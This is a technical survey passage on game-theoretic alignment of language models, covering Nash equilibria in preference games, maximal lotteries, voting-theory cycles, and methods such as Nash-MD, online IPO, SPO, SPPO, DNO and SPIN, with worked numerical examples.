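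Perolat and colleagues describe DeepNash as converging to an approximate Nash equilibrium. The theorem covers exact solutions in small games, and nobody can compute a best response in Stratego, so the claim rests on match results. KataGo also had a strong match record, but it lost to opponents trained to exploit it. Vincent de Boer, a former world champion and one of the DeepNash researchers, looked for weaknesses in successive versions, but the paper reports no test against an opponent trained solely to beat the final program.

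A later Stratego program, Ataraxos, keeps the regularisation but weakens it as training goes on, and adds search during play. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) reports that training Ataraxos cost a few thousand dollars in total.

### Magnetic mirror descent

R-NaD puts the penalty in the reward. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning*, put it in the update instead. Their method, magnetic mirror descent, adds one term to mirror descent:

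$$\pi_{t+1} = \arg\max_\pi \Big\{ \sum_a \pi(a)\,q_t(a) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \frac1\eta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_t) \Big\} .$$

Here $q_t(a)$ is the expected payoff of action $a$ against the opponent's current policy. One penalty ties the new policy to the previous one, and the other pulls it towards a reference policy, the "magnet". The solution is

$$\pi_{t+1}(a) \;\propto\; \big[\pi_t(a)\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)^{\beta\eta}\; e^{\eta q_t(a)}\big]^{1/(1+\beta\eta)} .$$

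With $\beta = 0$ this is multiplicative weights. As $\eta$ grows very large, it becomes the formula for the optimal policy in RLHF, with $q_t$ in place of the reward. (Several methods for training language models build on this update.)

If the magnet stays fixed, the last iterate converges to the regularised equilibrium. With a uniform magnet, economists call this a quantal response equilibrium, in which players choose better actions more often but still make mistakes. In the game with value 1/7, the row player should choose row 1 with probability 0.43. With $\beta = 1$, the method converges to 0.54, which guarantees a payoff of only −0.09. With $\beta = 0.1$, it converges to 0.44, which guarantees 0.12, close to the game's value of 0.14.

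Greater accuracy again takes more time. Sokota and colleagues proved that the total divergence from the regularised equilibrium shrinks by a factor of at least $1+\eta\beta$ per step, provided that $\eta \le \beta/L^2$, where $L$ is the largest absolute payoff. In this game $L$ is 3, so the divergence is guaranteed to halve in seven steps when $\beta = 1$, but the guarantee requires more than 600 when $\beta = 0.1$. Unlike the theory behind R-NaD, this result covers steps of finite size. In games with several moves, it applies to a version of the algorithm that works with whole plans. The version that updates each information set separately, as reinforcement learning does, converged in their experiments, but they did not prove that it always does.

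To reach the original equilibrium, they tried two variants, one that shrinks $\beta$ during training and one in which the magnet follows the current policy. On four small games, including Kuhn poker and Leduc hold'em, both reduced exploitability about as fast as CFR or faster, though CFR+ did best. *NashDreamer* (2026) still reports no known convergence result for a changing magnet or a shrinking penalty, and notes that exploitability stays above zero with a fixed uniform magnet.

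The method is also easy to add to existing software. For two larger games with hidden moves, Sokota and colleagues adapted a standard version of PPO and trained neural networks by self-play. They estimated each policy's exploitability by freezing it and training a new opponent against it for ten million steps. Between one million and ten million steps of training, ordinary PPO did not reliably become harder to exploit. The magnetic version did, and it also beat PPO in direct matches.

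## Human preferences as a zero-sum game, 1965–2026

The rules of Stratego determine who wins, but people decide which of a language model's responses to a prompt is better, and they often disagree. If their preferences supply the payoffs of a zero-sum game, developers can use the methods developed for poker and Stratego to look for its equilibrium. They also have to ask whether that equilibrium is a good target, a question voting theorists studied long before language models existed.

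### Condorcet's cycle and maximal lotteries

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, showed that majority votes can form a cycle even when every voter has a consistent ranking. Suppose a third of voters rank three responses in the order A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Whichever response the voters pick, two thirds of them would rather have a different one.

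An option that wins every head-to-head majority vote is a Condorcet winner. This example has none, just as rock–paper–scissors has no best action, and the remedy is again to choose at random. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, credit the idea to Germain Kreweras (1965) and Peter Fishburn (1984). Let $M_{ij}$ be the number of voters who prefer option $i$ to option $j$, minus the number who prefer $j$ to $i$. A lottery $\pi$, which gives each option a probability, is maximal if

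$$\pi^\top M \pi' \ge 0 \quad \text{for every lottery } \pi' .$$

No other lottery beats a maximal lottery on average. Since $M_{ji} = -M_{ij}$, the matrix describes a symmetric zero-sum game with value 0. The minimax theorem guarantees that a maximal lottery exists, and linear programming can find it. In Condorcet's example, the maximal lottery gives each response a probability of 1/3.

Machine learning researchers reached the same idea from a different problem. In *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2015), Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues studied a learner that tries two actions at a time and finds out only which one won. They defined a von Neumann winner as a mixture of actions that wins at least half the time against every action.

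### The preference game

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, applied this to language models. They replace the reward model of RLHF with a preference model, which takes two responses and estimates $P(y \succ y' \mid x)$, the probability that a random person prefers $y$ to $y'$ as an answer to prompt $x$. In the preference game, two policies answer the same prompt, and the first receives

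$$P(\pi \succ \pi') = \sum_x \rho(x) \sum_{y}\sum_{y'} \pi(y \mid x)\,\pi'(y' \mid x)\,P(y \succ y' \mid x),$$

while the second receives $1 - P(\pi \succ \pi')$. The Nash policy is the one that does best in the worst case:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi') .$$

The game is symmetric: both players have the same choices, and the same payoffs with the roles reversed. The most each can guarantee is therefore the same amount, $v$. The payoffs always sum to 1, and by the minimax theorem the two guarantees do too, so $2v = 1$. The Nash policy therefore wins at least half the time against any other policy, including the model that training started from. This win rate is an average over people, so a particular person could still prefer the other policy's response in every comparison.

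Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, doubt that such a pessimistic objective always suits a language model. A poker player faces an opponent who looks for weaknesses, but the opponent in the preference game is imaginary, and chatbot users do not choose rival answers to beat the chatbot's. The case for the Nash policy therefore depends on how it handles disagreements among people.

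### Three types of people

Munos and colleagues give an example with three responses and three types of people. Each type has a firm preference in one pair of responses and chooses at random within each of the other two pairs.

| Type | Share of people | Share if ε = 0.06 | Firm preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 − ε | 0.273 | $y_2$ over $y_1$ |
| 2 | 1/3 + ε/2 | 0.363 | $y_1$ over $y_3$ |
| 3 | 1/3 + ε/2 | 0.363 | $y_3$ over $y_2$ |

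With ε = 0.06, a random person prefers $y_2$ to $y_1$ with probability 0.637, because everyone of type 1 and half of everyone else choose $y_2$. The probability is 0.682 that a random person prefers $y_1$ to $y_3$, and the same for $y_3$ over $y_2$. These preferences form a cycle, so the Nash policy has to randomize among the three. It gives $y_1$ and $y_2$ a probability of $1/3 + \varepsilon/2$ each, or 0.363, and $y_3$ a probability of $1/3 - \varepsilon$, or 0.273.

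A Bradley–Terry reward model must rank the three responses. When the training data compare all pairs equally often, the best fit reproduces each response's average win rate, so the response with the highest win rate gets the highest reward. On average, $y_1$ wins 52.3% of its comparisons with the other two responses, $y_3$ 50% and $y_2$ 47.8%. Their fitted rewards are about 0.06, 0 and −0.06 respectively, and a policy that maximises reward without a penalty always gives $y_1$. If ε is slightly negative, $y_2$ has the highest win rate and the policy always gives $y_2$. The Nash policy changes only slightly when ε changes sign.

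Munos and colleagues argue that the Nash policy fits the diversity of preferences better. The size of its contrast with RLHF depends on the KL penalty. With a uniform reference policy and $\beta = 1$, RLHF would give $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$ probabilities of 0.35, 0.31 and 0.33. The penalty has to be as small as $\beta = 0.01$ for RLHF to give $y_1$ more than 99% of the time. The Nash policy doesn't follow the sizes of the groups either. Its largest probabilities go to $y_1$ and $y_2$, although only the smallest group firmly prefers $y_2$. In a three-way cycle, each response's probability is instead proportional to the margin between the other two.

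Another weakness of the reward model is that its scores depend on which responses the labellers saw. In the same example with ε = 0, suppose half of the sampled responses are $y_1$ and a quarter each are $y_2$ and $y_3$. Most comparisons then involve $y_1$, which $y_2$ tends to beat, so $y_2$ gets the highest reward. If the developer trains the policy towards $y_2$ and collects new data from it, $y_3$ gets the highest reward next, and then $y_1$. Repeated rounds of RLHF can therefore cycle like a self-play program that trains only against its latest version. A preference model estimates each pair separately, so it avoids this problem if it has enough data. With limited data, it will still be less accurate for pairs that rarely appear in it.

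### When Nash and RLHF agree

If the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right, the unpenalised game adds nothing. Let $y^*$ be the response with the highest reward. For every other response $y$,

$$P(y^* \succ y) = \sigma\big(r(y^*) - r(y)\big) > \tfrac12 ,$$

so $y^*$ is a Condorcet winner. Any policy that sometimes gives another response loses to "always $y^*$" more than half the time, so the Nash policy always gives $y^*$, just as unpenalised RLHF does. The argument uses only the fact that $y^*$ beats everything else. It therefore covers every case with a Condorcet winner, even if the Bradley–Terry model is wrong elsewhere.

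With a KL penalty the two policies can differ even when the Bradley–Terry model is right. The regularised equilibrium satisfies

$$\pi(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{P(y \succ \pi)/\beta},$$

whereas RLHF has $r(y)$ in place of $P(y \succ \pi)$. In the earlier two-response example, with rewards of 1 and 0 and $\beta = 1$, RLHF gives the better response 73% of the time. Its win probability against the other response is also 73%, but that is only 0.23 above a tie, so the regularised equilibrium gives it just 56% of the time. Most of this is a difference of scale. For small reward differences $\sigma(z)$ is close to $\tfrac12 + \tfrac{z}{4}$, so dividing $\beta$ by four nearly restores the match, at 72%.

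No rescaling helps when the rewards are far apart, as another example from Munos and colleagues shows. Three responses have rewards of 0, log 9 (about 2.20) and log 2 (about 0.69), and the policy must give $y_1$ exactly twice as often as $y_2$, as a strong penalty might require. Giving $y_1$ two thirds of the time and $y_2$ one third earns an average reward of 0.73, more than the 0.69 from always giving $y_3$. But people prefer $y_3$ to that mixture with probability

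$$\tfrac23 \cdot \tfrac23 + \tfrac13 \cdot \tfrac{2}{11} = \tfrac{50}{99} \approx 0.505 .$$

RLHF therefore picks the mixture, while the Nash policy always gives $y_3$. They differ because the average reward counts all of $y_2$'s large lead, but a win probability cannot exceed 1.

Koriyama and Liang find that the discrepancy disappears if the game instead pays the log-odds, $\log \frac{P(y \succ y')}{P(y' \succ y)}$. Under the Bradley–Terry model this payoff equals $r(y) - r(y')$, so neither player's choice affects what the other should do, and each faces the ordinary RLHF problem. Koriyama and Liang also connect the two methods when preferences only approximately follow the Bradley–Terry model. Starting from the reference policy, the first step is a penalised best response to it. This step is RLHF, with each response's average payoff against the reference policy as its reward. Later steps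 add the effect of cycles in the preferences, and when the cyclic part is small, the second step already captures most of that effect.

### How common are cycles?

The case for a preference game is strongest when majority preferences form cycles. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, show that if there are no ties, a reward model, Bradley–Terry or not, can give the majority-preferred response in every pair the higher score exactly when there is no cycle. In a cycle, each response would need a higher score than the next, so the first would need a higher score than itself. Without a cycle, the majority preferences rank the responses, and any scores that follow that ranking will work.

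Checking groups of three responses is enough to detect cycles. In a longer cycle where $y_1$ beats $y_2$ and $y_2$ beats $y_3$, these three responses form a cycle if $y_3$ beats $y_1$. Otherwise, $y_1$ beats $y_3$, and removing $y_2$ leaves a shorter cycle. Repeating this step eventually produces a cycle of three.

Liu and colleagues randomly drew the share of people who hold each of the six possible rankings of three responses, and found a cycle in about 6% of cases. If at least three labellers rank $n$ responses at random, the probability that no cycle exists shrinks exponentially as $n$ grows. The probability of a Condorcet winner falls more slowly, roughly as $1/\sqrt n$ with three labellers.

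Random rankings are unrealistic because some responses are better than others. Liu and colleagues therefore extend both results to the Luce model, which gives each response a weight $\lambda$. Every labeller builds a ranking from the top, choosing each next response with probability proportional to its weight. The extension requires the weights to stay within fixed limits as the number of responses grows.

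This extension is weaker evidence about human disagreement than it may seem. In the Luce model, a random person prefers response $i$ to response $j$ with probability $\lambda_i/(\lambda_i + \lambda_j)$, which is the Bradley–Terry formula with $r = \log \lambda$. The population's preferences therefore have no cycles, and a reward model can represent them perfectly. The cycles arise because a fixed number of labellers vote on more and more responses of similar quality. For a given set of responses with different weights $\lambda_i$, a large enough panel would almost certainly show no cycle.

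Cycles occur in real votes. In 2001 the political scientist Peter Kurrild-Klitgaard reported one in a poll that asked Danish voters who should be prime minister. But Liu and colleagues' results for language models are theorems and simulations, and a data set with only two responses per prompt cannot reveal a cycle. If cycles are rare among the responses a model would plausibly give, the unpenalised Nash policy will usually settle on one response per prompt.

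The Nash policy can give a single response even when preferences contain a cycle. Liu and colleagues give an example in which three responses beat each other in a cycle but a fourth beats each of them with 51% to 53% of the votes, so the Nash policy always gives the fourth. They prove that, without ties, the Nash policy gives a single response exactly when a Condorcet winner exists, and otherwise mixes at least three.

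### Majorities and irrelevant options

Maura-Rivero and colleagues compared the maximal lottery with a Bradley–Terry reward model on a prompt that asks for a favourite colour. Two of five people rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. Blue beats both other colours by three votes to two, so the maximal lottery always picks it. If every pair is compared equally often, red wins 70% of its comparisons, blue 60% and green 20%, so the Bradley–Terry model gives red the highest reward. In effect the model uses the Borda count, a voting rule that awards points by rank, here 7 for red, 6 for blue and 2 for green.

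Without green, red and blue are compared only with each other, and blue gets the higher reward. Adding green, which nobody ranks first, therefore changes the winner from blue to red.

They trained copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, on 2,048 simulated comparisons, some with RLHF and others with a self-play method that aims for the maximal lottery.

| Simulated preferences | RLHF answer | Self-play answer |
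|---|---|---|
| Five people, three colours | Red almost always | Blue almost always |
| Same people, without green | Blue almost always | Blue almost always |
| Three people in a cycle | One arbitrary colour | Each colour about 33% |

These experiments confirm that the training methods behave as the theory predicts, but they use one prompt and one-word answers, so they do not show that RLHF makes such mistakes on ordinary prompts. A related property of maximal lotteries could matter more for real models, which can word the same answer in many ways. Adding near-identical copies of one option does not change the lottery's probabilities for the others, whereas it can change which option wins a Borda count.

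Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, ask how much these properties depend on the exact payoffs. Their standard is Smith consistency, which requires a method to give only responses from the Smith set. This set is the smallest group of responses whose members all beat every response outside the group, and it extends the idea of a Condorcet winner to cases where none exists. For example, if three good responses beat one another in a cycle and each beats all of a hundred bad ones, the Smith set contains only the three.

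When there are no ties, the Nash policy gives only responses from the Smith set. An equilibrium strategy of the game restricted to that set wins at least half the time against any response in the set and more than half the time against any response outside it. A policy that ever gave an outside response would therefore lose to this strategy more than half the time, but a Nash policy never loses to any strategy more than half the time.

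Shi and colleagues replace the payoff $P(y \succ y')$ with a function $\Psi$ of it. If $\Psi$ is continuous at one half, the solution is Smith consistent exactly when

$$\Psi(t) + \Psi(1-t) = 2\Psi(\tfrac12) \;\text{ for all } t, \qquad \Psi(t) < \Psi(\tfrac12) \;\text{ for } t < \tfrac12 .$$

Both the win probability and the log-odds qualify. The choice between them still affects how the policy mixes within the Smith set, but often only a little. In the example with ε = 0.06, log-odds payoffs change the policy's probabilities from 0.363, 0.363 and 0.273 to 0.365, 0.365 and 0.269.

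Preference models' estimates are never exact, but to find a Condorcet winner, a model only has to identify which response in each pair the majority prefers, as long as it rates identical responses as tied. Smith consistency also requires the two probabilities for a pair to sum to 1, and Shi and colleagues note that several preference models in use do not guarantee this. For example, a model might give A a 0.60 probability of being preferred when A comes first, and B a 0.55 probability when B comes first. Averaging over both orders fixes the problem, giving A (0.60 + 0.45)/2 = 0.525 and B the remaining 0.475.

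### Matching the spread of opinion

A Smith-consistent policy can still ignore a large minority. If 60% of people prefer A to B, the Nash policy always gives A. A developer might instead want preference matching, in which the policy's responses reflect the whole spread of opinion, such as A 60% of the time and B 40%. Shi and colleagues prove that, even if the Bradley–Terry model holds, no payoff that is a smooth function of the pairwise preferences always makes such a policy the unique equilibrium.

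The theorem concerns games without a KL penalty. With log-odds payoffs, a uniform reference policy and $\beta = 1$, the regularised equilibrium under the Bradley–Terry model is proportional to $e^{r(y)}$, which does give A 60% and B 40%. But a real reference policy is far from uniform over possible texts, so the penalty pulls the policy towards what the earlier model tended to write instead of the opinions of the population.

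Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, propose giving each user several responses to choose from. Extra samples from the Nash policy may not help, because they can all be the same majority favourite. Cai and Zheng therefore use a game with $k+1$ players, in which each player gives one response and scores the probability that a random user likes that response best. In a symmetric equilibrium, each player wins with probability $1/(k+1)$, and no player can do better by switching to another response. A rival response therefore beats all $k$ samples from the equilibrium policy at most $1/(k+1)$ of the time. With three samples, at least one is guaranteed to be as good as the rival for 75% of users on average, and with nine, for 90%. No method can guarantee more in general.

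Suppose 51% of people prefer A and 49% prefer B. The two-player Nash policy always gives A, however many samples a user sees. With $k = 2$, and ties between identical responses split evenly, the three-player equilibrium gives A 53% of the time and B 47%. After two samples, 78% of those who prefer A and 72% of those who prefer B have seen their favourite. However, 22% of those who prefer A no longer see it, and every user has to read two answers.

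### Strength of preference

A majority vote also doesn't measure how much people care. Maura-Rivero and colleagues call the Borda choice of red counterintuitive, but all five people rank red first or second, while two rank blue last. If the three who prefer blue barely care and the other two strongly dislike it, red is the better compromise, but the Nash policy still picks blue.

One reply is that RLHF does not measure strength of preference either, since its labellers supply only choices. Another is that noisy choices contain some information about it. Suppose each person assigns the responses utilities between 0 and 1 and chooses by a personal Bradley–Terry model,

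$$P_i(y \succ y') = \sigma\big(s\,[u_i(y) - u_i(y')]\big),$$

where a larger $s$ makes choices more consistent. Let 60% of people value A at 0.1 and B at 0, while the other 40% value A at 0 and B at 0.9. The average utility is 0.06 for A and 0.36 for B. With $s = 10$, those who slightly prefer A choose it only 73% of the time, while the others almost always choose B. Overall A wins 44% of comparisons, so the Nash policy gives B. With $s = 50$, almost everyone chooses consistently, A wins 60%, and the Nash policy gives the response with one sixth of the average utility.

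Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the worst case by distortion, the largest possible ratio between the best achievable average utility and the average utility that a method delivers. When $s$ is large, Nash training has a distortion of about $s/2$, and they prove that no method based on such comparisons can guarantee a lower distortion. RLHF has a distortion of at least about $s$ without a KL constraint. With the constraint, its distortion can grow exponentially in $s$ or be unbounded, depending on which pairs the labellers compare.

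These worst-case results assume that every individual follows a Bradley–Terry model. They favour Nash training over RLHF, but the objection still partly holds. At $s = 50$, the guarantee still allows a policy to deliver only about 1/25 of the possible average utility. Avoiding that would require asking people how strongly they prefer a response as well as which one they prefer.

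## The first Nash and self-play methods for language models, 2023–2024

Finding the Nash policy for three responses takes a few lines of arithmetic, but a language model has too many possible responses to list, so training has to work from samples. The model samples several answers to a prompt, a preference model compares them, and an update shifts their probabilities. Keeping thousands of copies of a language model to play their average is also impractical. From late 2023, several research groups published methods that look for the equilibrium with a single network.

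### Nash-MD

Munos and colleagues proposed Nash-MD (Nash mirror descent) for the preference game with a KL penalty. Papers in this area often write $\tau$ for the strength of the penalty, which earlier formulas called $\beta$. At each step the opponent is a blend of the current policy and the reference policy:

$$\pi_t^{\text{mix}}(y) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\tau}\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\eta\tau},$$

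where $\eta$ is the step size. This is a geometric mixture, which averages the logarithms of the probabilities instead of the probabilities themselves. The next policy does as well as it can against the blend, minus a penalty for moving away from it:

$$\pi_{t+1} = \arg\max_\pi \big\{ \eta\, P(\pi \succ \pi_t^{\text{mix}}) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_t^{\text{mix}}) \big\} \;\propto\; \pi_t^{\text{mix}}(y)\, e^{\eta P(y \succ \pi_t^{\text{mix}})} .$$

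The formula on the right is multiplicative weights, except that each step starts from the blend and not from the current policy.

Suppose the three types of people in the earlier example are equally common. Then $y_2$ beats $y_1$, $y_1$ beats $y_3$ and $y_3$ beats $y_2$, each with probability 2/3. If the reference policy is uniform, so is the regularised equilibrium. Let $\eta = 1$ and $\tau = 0.1$, and suppose the current policy gives the three responses probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2.

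| | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy | 0.600 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| Blend with the reference policy | 0.573 | 0.213 | 0.213 |
| Win rate against the blend | 0.500 | 0.560 | 0.440 |
| Next policy | 0.573 | 0.226 | 0.201 |

The KL divergence from the equilibrium falls from 0.145 to 0.118. Ordinary multiplicative weights would move from the same starting point to (0.599, 0.214, 0.187), and the divergence would rise slightly, to 0.146.

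Let $D_t$ be the KL divergence between the regularised equilibrium $\pi^*$ and the policy $\pi_t$. The convergence proof rests on the inequality

$$D_{t+1} \;\le\; (1-\eta\tau)\,D_t + \eta\big[\tfrac12 - P_\tau(\pi^* \succ \pi_t^{\text{mix}})\big] + 2\eta^2,$$

where $P_\tau$ is the win probability adjusted for both players' penalties. No policy beats $\pi^*$ in the penalised game, so the bracket is never positive and the inequality also holds without it. What remains is a pull towards the equilibrium, which comes from the penalty, and an error that depends on the step size. With steps that shrink as $\eta_t = 2/(\tau(t+2))$, the result is

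$$D_T \;\le\; \frac{8}{\tau^2 (T+1)} .$$

This bound applies to the last policy, so the developer can discard the earlier ones. The bound is weak when the penalty is small. At $\tau = 0.1$, guaranteeing a divergence of 0.01 takes about 80,000 steps. A version that uses the current policy as the opponent also converges, but its known convergence rate depends on the smallest non-zero probability that the reference policy gives to any response, which is tiny for long texts.

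### The summarisation experiment

Munos and colleagues tested a neural version of Nash-MD on text summarisation. This version makes three changes that their convergence theorem does not cover. It takes a single gradient step instead of solving each update exactly, blends the current and reference policies one token at a time, and treats the reference policy's share of the blend as a separate parameter.

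The policy had 770 million parameters and trained for 10,000 steps. A larger model, trained on 92,820 human comparisons, supplied the preferences. PaLM 2, a much larger language model from Google, then judged pairs of summaries. The table shows how often it preferred each trained policy's summaries to those of a policy trained with RLHF.

| Reference policy's share of the opponent | Preferred to RLHF |
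|---|---|
| 0% (pure self-play) | 48.9% |
| 12.5% | 59.8% |
| 25% | 51.9% |
| 37.5% | 56.1% |
| 50% | 50.1% |
| 62.5% | 43.6% |
| 75% | 28.4% |
| 100% (best response to the starting model) | 14.8% |

Each figure comes from 2,000 comparisons, so its sampling error is at most 2.3 points. The uneven results between 12.5% and 50% suggest that chance differences between training runs also affect the figures.

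The policy trained only against the starting model did worse than self-play and RLHF even at beating that model. It won 94.3% of the time, compared with 98.3% for self-play and 99.0% for RLHF. Munos and colleagues suspect that it learned to write responses that scored well under the smaller preference model but not under PaLM 2.

The researchers also warn that the comparison between Nash training and RLHF was not fair. RLHF learned from a reward model and the other methods from a preference model, which agreed with human labels slightly more often (78% against 76% at best). The researchers had not tuned the settings heavily, and wanted to show that the method can run on a language model, not that it is superior. The 59.8% is also the best result from six mixtures, so a fresh run would probably score somewhat lower.

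### DPO and online IPO

Another line of work builds on a method that needs neither a reward model nor reinforcement learning. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced it under the abbreviation DPO and reported that, with almost no tuning, it did as well as existing RLHF algorithms or better. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out the derivation. The optimal RLHF policy is $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\tau}/Z(x)$, and solving this for the reward gives

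$$r(x,y) = \tau \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \tau \log Z(x).$$

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so the troublesome $Z(x)$ cancels. Let

$$h = \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

be the amount by which the policy has shifted towards the winner and away from the loser. The reward model's loss then turns into a loss for the policy itself, $-\log \sigma(\tau h)$. At the start $h$ is zero and the loss is 0.69. If the winner becomes twice as probable and the loser half as probable, then $h = \log 4$, and with $\tau = 0.1$ the loss falls to 0.63.

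This loss keeps falling as $h$ grows, so if the data always favour the same response, training can push the other's probability towards zero. Identity preference optimisation, or IPO, prevents this by using the loss $\big(h - \tfrac{1}{2\tau}\big)^2$. If the first of two responses wins with probability $p$, the average loss is lowest when the shift towards it is $(p - \tfrac12)/\tau$. At $\tau = 0.1$ and $p = 0.7$ the shift is 2, which multiplies the odds of the first response by 7.4. Even if the first response always wins, the shift stops at 5. The resulting policy is a best response, with a KL penalty, to whichever policy supplied the comparisons.

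DPO and IPO usually learn from a fixed set of comparisons. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, instead drew both responses from the policy in training and had a preference model label them. This turns IPO into a form of self-play. Its only stationary point is the regularised equilibrium, and on average its updates have the same direction as self-play updates in the regularised game. Online DPO can instead have a stationary point at the RLHF policy if the Bradley–Terry model is right. When only two responses are possible, the regularised equilibrium is not a stationary point of online DPO unless people are evenly divided between them.

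Calandriello and colleagues compared the methods on summarisation, using PaLM 2 as the judge. They chose settings separately for each method and trained each one three times. Online IPO won 60.8% of the time against online DPO and 62.1% of the time against Nash-MD. A version of online IPO that used Nash-MD's blended opponent did no better than the standard version. The best blend's advantage over pure self-play in the earlier experiment, where it won 59.2% of the time, may therefore have come from the choice of settings.

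They conclude that online IPO came closer to a Nash equilibrium than the other methods. The results do not quite support this, because a policy can beat five others and still lose to an opponent trained to beat it, as KataGo did.

### SPO

In *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) dropped the fixed reference policy and sought the equilibrium of the original preference game. Training two language models as no-regret learners would find it, but Swamy and colleagues showed that one model is enough because the game is symmetric. Two copies of the same algorithm that start with the same policy face the same payoffs, make the same updates and remain identical. A single copy can therefore play both sides, and its average policy approaches the equilibrium as fast as its average regret falls.

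In their method, self-play preference optimisation (SPO), a response earns the share of other samples from the same model that it beats. If the model writes five answers and the preference model prefers one of them to three of the other four, that answer gets a reward of 0.75. For language models the update would be

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y \mid x)\, e^{\eta P(y \succ \pi_t \mid x)},$$

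which is multiplicative weights again.

Swamy and colleagues tested SPO on small choice problems and simulated robots rather than language models, because they could build cyclic preferences into these tasks. With three options and three groups of voters, SPO learned the equilibrium mixture almost exactly, whereas a reward model always led the policy to a single option.

Another test used a four-legged robot on a flat surface. A finishing point lost to any point in the 45-degree slice ahead of it, so the preferences formed a cycle. During training, the robot's finishing point kept moving in a circle. Averaged over training, the finishing points covered every direction, as the equilibrium requires. However, the practical version of SPO returns the policy that scores best on a validation test rather than the average.

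When the researchers flipped some of the preference labels at random, reward models still did better than SPO on some tasks. A reward model averages out part of the noise by pooling many comparisons, while SPO used each noisy label directly.

### SPPO and DNO

Two methods turned the SPO update into a loss for language models. Taking logarithms of the update gives

$$\log \frac{\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} = \eta\, P(y \succ \pi_t \mid x) - \log Z_t(x).$$

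Samples from a policy beat other samples from it half the time on average, so for small steps $\log Z_t(x)$ is close to $\eta/2$. *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024), whose method has the abbreviation SPPO, uses this to set a target for every response and fits the policy by least squares:

$$\Big(\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} - \eta\big(\hat P(y \succ \pi_t \mid x) - \tfrac12\big)\Big)^2 .$$

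The estimate $\hat P$ is the response's average win rate against other samples for the same prompt. With $\eta = 1$, a response that wins 80% of its comparisons should become 35% more probable, and one that wins 30% should become 18% less probable. The new policy, fitted to these targets, generates the next batch. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes SPPO as the preference game with the reference policy replaced by the current policy.

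*Direct Nash Optimization* (2024), or DNO, works with pairs of responses, so that $Z_t(x)$ cancels exactly. Let $r_t(y)$ be the probability that $y$ beats a sample from the current policy, and let $h_t$ be the same shift as in DPO but measured from $\pi_t$. DNO trains the policy so that

$$\sigma(h_t/\eta) \quad\text{matches}\quad \sigma\big(r_t(y_1) - r_t(y_2)\big).$$

When the two sides match, $h_t = \eta\,(r_t(y_1) - r_t(y_2))$, as the SPO update requires. With $\eta = 1$ and win rates of 0.8 and 0.3, the target on the right is 0.62. Ordinary DPO would set the target to 1, as if the first response were certain to win.

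The practical version of DNO gives up that refinement. In each round it does the following:

1. It samples several responses to each prompt and adds a "gold" answer from a stronger model.
2. The stronger model scores all of them.
3. Pairs with clearly different scores go into the training set, along with some pairs from earlier rounds.
4. The policy trains on these pairs with the DPO loss, and the current policy serves as the reference.

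Since win rates lie between 0 and 1, the correct target cannot exceed $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$, but the DPO loss uses a target of 1. The justification is that rescaling the rewards brings the correct target closer to 1 for pairs with a large gap. However, a gap of two points on a grading scale only roughly indicates a large gap in win rate, and the theorem about the average policy does not apply to this procedure.

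### SPIN

*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024) introduced SPIN, which trains a model in rounds on pairs of answers to the same prompts. The winner in each pair is a fixed example answer from supervised fine-tuning, usually from a person, and the loser is an answer from the model's previous version. In each round, the model learns to make the examples more probable than those answers. Although SPIN is named for self-play, it differs from the preference game because the example always wins.

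SPIN's training resembles that of a generative adversarial network. Once the model writes answers with the same distribution as the human examples, winners and losers are statistically identical. No change to the policy can then separate them on average, so training stops improving the model. SPIN can therefore only train the model to imitate the examples, and it labels the model's answer the loser even when that answer is better than the human's.

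The method can be useful below that ceiling because it needs no new preference labels. SPIN performed about as well after its first round as DPO did when trained on 62,000 new comparisons, and after its second round it outperformed DPO on most of the test sets.

### AlpacaEval and the biases of its judges

Researchers usually compare these methods on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of 805 prompts. For each prompt, a language model judge chooses between the tested model's answer and a fixed opponent's, and the tested model's share of wins is its raw win rate. Because judges tend to favour long answers, the benchmark also reports a length-controlled win rate, which uses a regression to estimate what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long. With the default judge and opponent, the length-controlled rankings correlate at 0.98 with those of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote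 on chatbots' answers.

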